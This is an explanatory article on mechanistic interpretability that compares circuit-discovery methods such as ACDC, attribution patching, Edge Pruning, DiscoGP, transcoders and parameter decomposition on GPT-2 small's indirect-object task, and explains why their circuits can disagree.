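# How to decide between interpretability methods that disagree about a model's circuits

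## What is a circuit, and when do two accounts of one really disagree?

A circuit is the part of a neural network that carries out one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Training sets a network's millions or billions of weights automatically, and nobody records what they are for, so researchers have to study the network's internal computations to learn how it does something.

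Two methods for finding circuits, run on the same model and behaviour, will often return different circuits. Some of these disagreements are real, meaning that at least one answer must be wrong. Many others arise because two researchers measured different things or described the same thing at different levels of detail.

### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next.

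Inside the model, each position in the text has its own list of numbers, which starts out representing only the token at that position. The layers then add to the list. A layer holds several attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Each head and MLP reads from the list and adds its own output back in:

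new list = old list + outputs of the layer's heads + output of the layer's MLP

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Because everything is addition, the list that reaches a late layer is simply the original token's numbers plus the output of every earlier component. A researcher can take that sum apart and ask about one term at a time. (There is also a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which most analyses leave out for simplicity.)

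Drawing each of those terms as an edge gives the computational graph. Its nodes are the heads and MLPs, plus the input and the output, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first one's output is part of the second one's input. In a transformer, nearly every pair of components has an edge.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but it is still the model researchers most often use to compare methods. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in its graph. Of these, 31,320 run into attention heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. The heads account for so many because each has three inputs: a query and a key, which together determine which positions the head attends to, and a value, which determines what it copies from them. A circuit is a subset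 of these edges that connects the input to the output.

### The standard task, and how to intervene on it

The field's usual test case, indirect object identification (IOI), comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit averaged 3.56 higher. This gap, called the logit difference, is the most common measure of performance on the task.

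Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which work in roughly three steps. Duplicate-token heads respond to a name that has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer later heads' attention away from that name. Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

Much of the evidence for claims like these comes from activation patching, which takes three runs of the model:

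1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence while the researcher saves every component's output.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a slightly different sentence that lacks the relevant cue. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.
3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two sentences again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the value from the other run. If the answer shifts, that component carries something that differs between the sentences.

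A researcher can also patch a single edge, so that only one later component receives the swapped value.

Putting a corrupted value into the clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary, while putting a clean value into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that the two results can differ widely. Suppose component C fires only if A and B both do. Noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising A has no effect because B still activates C, but denoising A alone restores the behaviour. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, as other heads took over the copying.

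Patching also detects only what differs between the two sentences. If the corrupted sentence has new names in the same grammatical pattern, patching shows where the model represents the names. Keeping the names but swapping the roles of giver and receiver shows where it represents who the indirect object is. Researchers who use different corrupted sentences are therefore asking different questions, so it isn't surprising if they get different answers.

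Ablation means overwriting a component's signal to remove its effect. Common versions include zero ablation, which replaces the signal with zeros, and mean ablation, which replaces it with an average over many inputs. Zero ablation gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the signal's usual average. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the averaged inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name repeats.

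Resampling ablation replaces the component's value with the one it takes on another input, often the corrupted sentence. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses it because it keeps the sums flowing through the network within their normal range. The choice of ablation may change which circuit a method recovers for the same model and task, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes.

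### Circuit faithfulness, and other things called faithfulness

To score a whole circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the model's performance survives. Hanna and colleagues put the result on a common scale:

circuit faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the full model's score on the clean inputs, b′ is its score on the corrupted inputs, and m is the score with only the circuit intact. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on corrupted inputs. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues reached a logit difference of 3.10, against the model's 3.56. They used mean ablation and a simpler score, but the formula gives the 87% they report if b′ is zero. The value can exceed 1 because some heads make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the model.

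Bhaskar and colleagues instead score the match with KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This compares probabilities across the model's whole vocabulary rather than for just two names.

All of these scores compare outputs. Bhaskar and colleagues themselves warn that a circuit with perfect faithfulness can still misrepresent the computation in the full model. But "faithfulness" is also a common word for how well an explanation matches that computation, which such a score can miss. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates behavioural faithfulness (the explanation and the model give the same outputs) from explanatory faithfulness (they go through the same internal steps). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) contrasts "ontological faithfulness" (an explanation describes what is really there) with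 instrumental adequacy (interventions based on it work).

The word "faithfulness" appears in three terms with different meanings. Circuit faithfulness is the score above. Mechanistic faithfulness is the stronger property of following the steps the model itself takes. The causal faithfulness assumption, which is unrelated to the other two, comes from causal discovery, the study of how to infer causes from data. It is the assumption that every statistical independence in the data reflects the structure of the causal graph.

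### Measuring overlap

The usual way to compare two circuits is Jaccard overlap, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, two made-up circuits for IOI might both have an inhibition head S that feeds a name mover N. In circuit A, a duplicate-token head D signals to S that a name is repeated. Circuit B instead uses an induction head I, which detects repetition by a different mechanism.

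| Circuit | Edges |
|---|---|
| A | input→D, D→S, S→N, input→N, N→output |
| B | input→I, I→S, S→N, input→N, N→output |

The circuits share three of their seven distinct edges, an overlap of 0.43. They share two of their four heads, so counting heads instead gives 0.50. The overlap between circuits in real models can be far lower. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two edge sets for IOI in GPT-2 small, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both perform the task perfectly but share 96 of 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%.

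Two accounts with a low overlap score do not necessarily contradict each other. If a fifty-edge circuit contains every edge of a five-edge one, their overlap is only 0.10. In Wang and colleagues' account, the model uses duplicate-token heads and induction heads side by side, so A and B would each describe only part of the mechanism.

### Kinds of disagreement

Sometimes two accounts differ because they divide the network into different units. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with 2,041 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each position in the text, which produces about 590,000 edges for IOI sentences. Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that nodes can also be features, meaning patterns of activity that correspond to a concept. Circuits of features often describe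 the model's decision on one prompt, whereas circuits of heads and MLPs usually describe performance over a whole dataset. The overlap between two circuits with different units can't be computed until someone translates one set of units into the other.

Accounts that use the same units can still select different edges. Whether the difference matters depends on whether the edges have different functions. Running each circuit on the other's inputs can show this, but counting edges cannot. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, and circuits for different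 rules 0.21. The parts specific to one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule. When the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in a plain copying task, the circuits again had different edges, but they largely worked on each other's inputs.

Two researchers may also agree on every edge and disagree about the algorithm. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal that could mean "avoid the name John" or "avoid the position where that name first appeared". Wang and colleagues separated the two using sentences in which only one of the signals was present or correct, and found that both matter, but position matters more than name.

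The most consequential disagreements are about what the model will do. For example, the rules "drop any name that appears twice and output the other" and "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause" give the same answer on every standard IOI sentence. But if a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" is added in the middle, both names appear twice, and only the rule about subjects still yields "Mary". On prompts like this, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, against 0.7% normally. When the extra mention was of John instead of Mary, the rate was only 0.4%, so the errors weren't caused simply by adding a sentence. This is decent evidence for duplicate detection, which is what the circuit implies. But the model still got most of the prompts right, so the rule about duplicates can't fully explain its behavior.

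### When two accounts cannot both be true

Suppose a small network takes three numbers a, b and c and outputs their sum. Here are three accounts of it:

- The network adds the three numbers.
- Unit U holds a + b, and the network then adds c.
- Unit U holds b + c, and the network then adds a.

"The network adds the three numbers" is compatible with either of the more detailed accounts because it only leaves out the intermediate step. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of low-level details. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) also ties an interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction. It includes hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10, some by sorting the list and others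 by looking for duplicates. "It sorts" describes a network that sorts in either direction, but not one that only looks for duplicates.

The two detailed accounts of U agree on the output for every input, but they conflict about what happens when U is patched. Suppose we run the network on 4, 5 and 7 and save the value of U, then run it on 1, 2 and 3 and overwrite U with the saved value. If U holds a + b, the saved value is 9 and the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. If U holds b + c, the saved value is 12 and the output will be 12 + 1 = 13.

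*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that fits this case. Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The condition about place is strict, because it counts two explanations as incompatible even when both could be true. For example, a network could compute a + b twice, in U and in another unit V, so that "U holds a + b" and "V holds a + b" are both true. "U alone carries the sum" and "V alone carries the sum" do conflict, and people who speak of "the" circuit for a task tend to assume the "alone" without arguing for it. An experiment can help here too. If the output is still right after U is ablated, U was not the only carrier.

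## How do the competing methods arrive at a circuit?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit largely by hand, and researchers have since automated much of that work. An automated method needs units to build the circuit from and a rule for deciding which to keep. Some methods use the model's heads and MLPs as units and search over the edges between them. Others first learn new units from the model's activations or weights. These choices partly determine what kind of circuit the method finds.

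### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies a computational graph, a set of prompts with corrupted versions, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with the full graph as the candidate circuit.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time.
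3. Give the edge its corrupted value, while every edge removed so far also stays corrupted, and run the model.
4. If the KL divergence from the full model's output rises by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.

In one test of ACDC, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit that researchers had already found by hand.

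ACDC's result depends on several choices that have little to do with the model. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit, and τ has no natural value. The order in which ACDC tests edges is also arbitrary. Conmy and colleagues go from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. In one of their experiments, the order affected the result. ACDC never retests an edge it has removed, even if later removals would have made that edge important.

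The circuit a method finds can also depend on the metric. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference for IOI, ACDC missed the heads that make the right name less likely. With KL divergence it found them, but only at very small thresholds.

### Estimating the effect of each edge

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests, which becomes impractical for large models. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges by Bhaskar and colleagues' count. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the problem by estimating the effect of corrupting an edge instead of measuring it. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is:

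change in loss ≈ (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of the loss with respect to v's input)

The loss is a number that rises as the model does worse, such as the logit difference with its sign flipped. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as v's input changes, so multiplying it by the change in that input estimates the total effect. Scoring every edge in the graph takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients. The researcher then builds a circuit from the highest-scoring edges.

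The gradient-based estimate works well only if the loss changes at a constant rate between the clean value and the corrupted one. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a fairly weak correlation between the estimates and the measured effects of patching (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as the measured effects. The estimate can also be too small. If the loss is flat around the clean value, the gradient there is zero and so is the estimate, however much the loss would change closer to the corrupted value.

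KL divergence is an extreme case of this. On the clean input, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every edge. EAP therefore can't use ACDC's default metric.

Hanna and colleagues developed EAP-IG to deal with flat spots. IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for working out which parts of an input matter. Instead of taking the gradient only at the clean input, EAP-IG blends the corrupted and clean inputs in several proportions and averages the gradients:

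score = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (average gradient over m blends)

Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. They blend the numerical representations of the words because no sentence is halfway between one with "John" and one with "Sally". They also rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, so components that work against the right answer can stay in the circuit.

Both versions score each edge separately with the rest of the graph intact, but in the final circuit nearly everything else is corrupted. An edge that matters only when another is corrupted can therefore get a low score even though it is essential.

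### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, considers all the edges together. It leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a mask z, a number between 0 and 1. What component v receives along the edge from u is then:

z × (u's current output) + (1 − z) × (u's corrupted output)

When an edge's mask z is 1, the edge works normally, and when z is 0, it carries only the corrupted signal. Training adjusts all the masks at once to minimise the KL divergence from the full model, plus a penalty that pushes the circuit towards a target level of sparsity. Random noise in the masks during training helps them settle at 0 or 1, and a final cut-off, such as 0.5, sets any that remain in between to 0 or 1.

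Edge Pruning trains its masks together, so it can account for how edges interact, which Bhaskar and colleagues say ACDC and EAP fail to do. Because the masks are trained, they can also fit quirks of the training prompts, so Bhaskar and colleagues score their circuits on separate test prompts. With masks on edges alone, training had trouble reaching high sparsity, so they added a mask for each component that can cut all its outgoing edges at once. This probably favours circuits that use fewer components.

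*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines the two approaches by using EAP to mask out unpromising edges and then running Edge Pruning on the rest. This narrows the search, but it can carry EAP's mistakes into the second stage. For example, S-inhibition heads may get low scores even though they matter in combination with other components, so the cut-off has to allow for such components.

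DiscoGP, from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, learns masks for individual weights as well as for edges. Its loss has three parts:

- The faithfulness loss is low when the circuit gives the full model's answer a high probability.
- The completeness loss is low when the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, gives every candidate answer the same probability.
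- The sparsity loss is the share of weights and edges that the circuit keeps.

DiscoGP also sets whatever it removes to zero, whereas Edge Pruning substitutes a corrupted value. This is a disagreement about what a circuit should be able to do. Yu and colleagues argue that corrupted and average values still contain information about the original input, so a circuit can appear to work while relying on components that were supposedly removed. When they tested well-known circuits with everything else set to zero, performance fell to near-random levels. They think the noise that Wang and colleagues saw with zero ablation reflects a weakness in the circuit, not the test.

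Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different circuits. Suppose an early head does the same thing on the clean and corrupted sentences, such as marking where a clause begins, and later heads need that signal. Edge Pruning can drop the head without hurting performance because the corrupted value works just as well, but DiscoGP has to keep it. This may partly explain why Yu and colleagues found that heads in the lower layers are crucial, which earlier circuits had largely missed.

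Training starts from random values, so DiscoGP can also return a different circuit each time. The differences don't seem to come from failed runs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that even the worst run across its tasks kept 82% accuracy, and no circuit used more than 4.3% of the edges.

### Learning new units from activations

Heads and MLPs are large, and each does many unrelated jobs. A single MLP layer in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, so an edge into it reveals little about what happens inside. Neurons are smaller but often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting those directions overlap.

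A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write its two steps as:

z = σ(Uh + b), then ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the model's activation at one place, z is a much longer list of feature values, ĥ is the reconstruction of h from z, and σ is a simple function that sets most of the feature values to zero. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to minimise the squared difference between h and ĥ while keeping few features active. Each column of D is then a candidate for a direction that the model uses. The researcher chooses the number of features, so a dictionary with a million entries isn't evidence that the model has a million concepts.

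To find a circuit of such features, Marks and colleagues put SAEs into the model's computational graph and used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the task, much as EAP does for edges. They kept the features with the largest effects. The part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct became an extra unit called an error node, so that the graph still accounted for the whole signal. In Shi and colleagues' summary of the results for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 features explained most of the behaviour, while it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half. But the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller still and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so a substantial part of the computation was in what the SAEs had failed to capture.

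SAEs describe activations at one point, but they don't say how an MLP turns one set of features into the next. A transcoder is trained to do this. It reads the MLP's input and predicts its output through a wide layer in which few features are active. If earlier feature i feeds a later feature j directly through the residual stream, its contribution is:

(activation of i) × (direction i writes to · direction j reads from)

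The first factor changes with the prompt. The second depends only on the transcoders' weights, so the connection between two features is the same on every prompt. With SAEs, the same path would go through the MLP's own nonlinear function, and its strength would vary with the input. But the fixed connection is a property of the transcoder, and it describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP well.

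A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

- reconstruction: the squared error between the real and predicted MLP outputs, added up over layers
- sparsity: λ × the sum over features of tanh(c × size of the feature's output weights × its activation)

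The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts how many features are active. If the same signal persists through seven layers, per-layer transcoders may need a feature in each layer to represent it, but a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature, which is penalized once. This makes the graphs shorter, but they may skip steps that the model takes.

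### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use these features to trace how a model arrives at its answer to a particular prompt. They first replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. They tested this replacement on a varied set of prompts that an 18-layer model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. With their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of these prompts.

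A stand-in that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a single answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They add error nodes that supply exactly what the transcoder missed, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected version reproduces the model's output exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that it works in the same way. To test whether it does, they change features and see whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

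With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and tokens, and each contribution becomes an edge in a graph. The graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%.

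For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each connect to features for producing their first letter, and those features connect to the output. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the attention heads attend, which their method takes as given.

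A graph built with fixed attention can show that "Mary" was copied to the output, but not why the heads attended to "Mary" rather than "John". This is a serious gap for a task like IOI, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend. The graph could therefore disagree with a circuit from ACDC without either being wrong.

### Using the neurons as they are

A researcher can also use individual neurons instead of a learned dictionary. ACDC can run on any graph, including one whose nodes are neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that their attribution graphs can use MLP neurons in place of transcoder features.

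The model itself computes each neuron's value, so neuron circuits involve no reconstruction error and no extra training run that could come out differently next time. But they tend to need many more units, as in the subject–verb example, and a neuron may be involved for reasons unrelated to its label.

How much a single neuron matters may also depend on the size of the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that responded to French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Using neurons as the units of a circuit avoids one kind of approximation, but it assumes that the model's computation divides along the same lines as its architecture.

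### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the model's weights, which carry out the computation. The method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any given input. If so, it should be possible to split the weights into parts, a few of which are enough for each input.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), looks for components that add up to the original weights, are individually simple, and are needed only a few at a time. It uses attributions to decide which components matter on an input. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) replaces this step with learned, randomly sampled masks, which makes it cheaper and less sensitive to its settings. It also works with smaller pieces, called rank-one subcomponents. Each of these reads a single direction from a layer's input and writes a single direction to its output:

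weight matrix ≈ sum of (direction written) × (direction read)

There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduces the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). A separate network learns to give each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. During training, the subcomponent's strength can take any value from g to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 must stay at full strength, but one with g = 0 can be removed wholly, partly or not at all, and the output should stay the same in every case.

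There are too many combinations to check, so VPD samples some at random and uses an optimiser to search for the combination that does the most damage. Each kind of sample gives one of the five terms in VPD's loss. Two more terms penalise the number of important subcomponents on each input and how often each subcomponent is important across the data. The fifth keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

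VPD requires the unimportant components to be removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this with a fake decomposition. It has a separate component for every training input, which produces the right output on that input and is called important only there, plus one more component that makes the total equal the original weights. This works perfectly if all the unimportant components are always removed together, but it is only a lookup table and has nothing to do with how the network computes. VPD's masks leave a few of the unimportant components switched on, and these interfere with the answer.

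VPD split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever in real use, and an average of 205 were important at any one position. Gradient attributions between the important subcomponents then give the circuit for a particular prompt. Many subcomponents in the attention layers span several heads, so a method that treats the head as its smallest unit could not have separated them.

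### Does this assume less?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition requires fewer assumptions than transcoders do about the form of the model's computation. A transcoder replaces part of the network with a module that has a different architecture, usually a much wider one. It can therefore perform computations that the original could not, and the researcher has to know enough about the real computation to choose a suitable architecture. Parameter components are another way of writing the original network's weights, and any combination of them is a set of weights that the original architecture could have had.

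Shi and colleagues report that VPD used a similar number of subcomponents whether it had half as many available as in the main experiment or four times as many. The number of active transcoder features, however, grew with the size of the dictionary. This is some evidence that the size of a VPD circuit depends less on the researcher's settings than the size of a transcoder circuit does.

Staying within the original architecture still leaves many ways to divide the weights. VPD favours rank-one pieces that are rarely needed, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of simplicity to justify that choice. VPD also assumes that mechanisms add up linearly in the weights, and Shi and colleagues note that Olah and colleagues have questioned this assumption. VPD only partly meets its own standard. After a 20-step search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces,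 removing those pieces gave a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2, a drastic change in the output.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each piece of the weights to a feature learned simultaneously from activations. They train the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they came from instead of the model's final output. They tried adding VPD's removal tests but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, so the two families of methods are less distinct than they first appear. On IOI, their method finds pieces of individual heads, such as a duplicate-token piece in one head and an induction piece in another that both feed an S-inhibition head. The result is close to Wang and colleagues' circuit but more detailed.

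### An OR gate

A small example makes the differences between these methods easier to see. Components A1 and A2 each output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Component B adds the two signals but can't go above 1, and B's value is the output:

output = B = min(1, A1 + A2)

Either component is enough to turn B on, so this is an OR gate, and noising and denoising give different results. Corrupting A1 alone in the clean run (noising) leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, while restoring A1 alone in the corrupted run (denoising) raises it from 0 to min(1, 1 + 0) = 1. The same is true of A2. Even with correct measurements, a researcher who only corrupts components would conclude that neither matters, while one who only restores them would conclude that both do.

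ACDC tests edges in sequence and leaves the ones it removes corrupted. If it tests A1 first, the output doesn't change, so it removes A1's edge. When it then tests A2, the output falls to min(1, 0 + 0) = 0, so it keeps A2. If it tests A2 first, it keeps A1 instead. The two possible circuits are input→A1→B→output and input→A2→B→output. Each has perfect circuit faithfulness, but they share only one of five edges, an overlap of 0.20.

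EAP finds neither component because the gradient is zero on the clean input, where A1 + A2 is 2, well past the point where B stops rising. EAP-IG does better because it averages the gradient over five blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. If both components rise steadily from the corrupted input to the clean one, their sum at those blends is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. B is still rising at the first two, so the average gradient is 0.4 and both edges get a score of that size.

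Edge Pruning needs only one of the two edges to match the output, and its sparsity penalty favours dropping the other. Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the masks' initial values influence which one survives. DiscoGP's completeness loss can push towards keeping both, because otherwise the rest of the model would still get the answer right through the second route. This holds only if B stays connected to the output when the circuit is removed. If removing the circuit also cuts that connection, the behaviour disappears anyway, and the loss does not push towards including the second route.

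In an attribution graph where A1, A2 and B are features, A1 and A2 would both appear, each with an edge of weight 1 to B. The graph would look the same if B needed both of them. B is an OR gate if it turns on when its input exceeds 0.5 and an AND gate if it turns on above 1.5, but in both cases its input is 1 + 1 = 2. The graph records what each component contributed on this prompt, but not B's threshold.

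VPD must mark at least one of the two routes as important, since removing both breaks the behaviour. Marking only one is enough to pass its removal test, so its penalty on the number of important pieces may lead it to leave out the other.

Real models contain less clear-cut structures like this, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the name movers fail. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually compensate for only part of what is lost, about 70% in one study. Corrupting the main component therefore still has a visible effect, and whether ACDC keeps that component depends on τ.

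Chen, Zhu and colleagues looked for such gates in GPT-2 small by running ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning in both directions. They labelled an edge as part of an OR gate if only restoring found it, and as part of an AND gate if only corrupting found it. They assigned edges found both ways to what they call ADDER gates, where each input contributes separately. The labels depend on the two circuits being similar in size, since otherwise an edge may be missing from one only because its cut-off was stricter. Still, the IOI results make sense, because the OR gates almost always combined heads that do the same job in Wang and colleagues' account, while the AND gates usually combined heads with different jobs.

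They also changed each method to use both kinds of patching at once, and the circuits then varied less between random seeds. For Edge Pruning on IOI, with circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of differences between two runs fell by about 90. At least some of the variation between runs therefore seems to arise because a method that looks for the smallest working circuit has to choose arbitrarily between interchangeable routes.

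### The methods compared

| Method | Unit | Objective | Built-in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges between components chosen by the researcher | Remove each edge whose corruption raises KL divergence by less than τ | One of several redundant routes, depending on the order of testing |
| EAP | The same edges | Rank edges by their estimated effect, using the gradient at the clean input | Edges with an effect near the clean input |
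| EAP-IG | The same edges | Rank edges using an average gradient between the corrupted and clean inputs | Edges with an effect anywhere along that path, scored separately |
| Edge Pruning | The same edges | Match the model's output with few edges, using corrupted values for the rest | A small set of edges that carries what differs between the two inputs |
| DiscoGP | Edges and individual weights | Match the model's answer, leave the remainder at chance, and keep little | Circuits that work with everything else set to zero |
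| SAE feature circuits | Learned features of activations, plus error nodes | Rebuild activations from few features, then keep those with large estimated effects | Concepts that correspond to rarely active directions |
| Per-layer transcoders with attribution graphs | Learned features that each write to one layer | Predict each MLP's output from few features | Additive steps within each layer, with attention taken as given |
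| Cross-layer transcoders with attribution graphs | Learned features that write to many layers | Predict all MLP outputs from few features | Short paths, with attention taken as given |
| Neurons | The model's own neurons | Depends on the search applied to them | Computation that follows the architecture's own divisions |
| Parameter decomposition (VPD) | Rank-one pieces of weight matrices | Rebuild the weights from pieces that are removable in any combination when unimportant | Simple pieces that few inputs need |

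## How far apart are their answers in practice?

Analysts can get very different circuits from the same software by choosing different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the circuits differ, with a legal question in mind. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documents describing the system's general logic. A circuit could supply that description, but it would be of little use if a second competent analyst working on the same model would have filed a different circuit.

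### Thousands of defensible settings

Mahale studied the IOI task in GPT-2 small with one published software library and varied seven choices: the objective used to score edges, the type of ablation, the corrupted sentences, the evaluation metric, the threshold that determines circuit size, the prompt template and the random seed, which here selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale also registered the analysis plan before the main run, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

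One of the seven objectives crashed on the library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each gave a circuit, and the median overlap between pairs of these circuits was 4%.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a simple statement of the kind a company might file. The main version of the statement gives the circuit's main location in the model (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Pairs of setting combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, from 28.5%, in the late layers.

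When two analysts standardise only one choice, their statements still differ in most pairs. The evaluation metric matters most, but analysts who use the same metric still differ in 59.4% of pairs. Using the same type of ablation only reduces disagreement to 70.1%.

### How much of this is circuit size?

The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a large difference in size is enough to keep the overlap between two circuits low. Based on Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, about 47% of pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, which caps their overlap at 4%. The median overlap of 4% therefore largely reflects disagreement about how many edges to keep, and is much weaker evidence of disagreement about which edges matter.

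Overlap can be much higher between circuits of equal size. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, always keeping the top 5% of edges. The average overlap was between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what varied. The comparison is indirect because the prompts changed rather than the settings, but it suggests that 4% is a poor guide to how much circuits of equal size differ.

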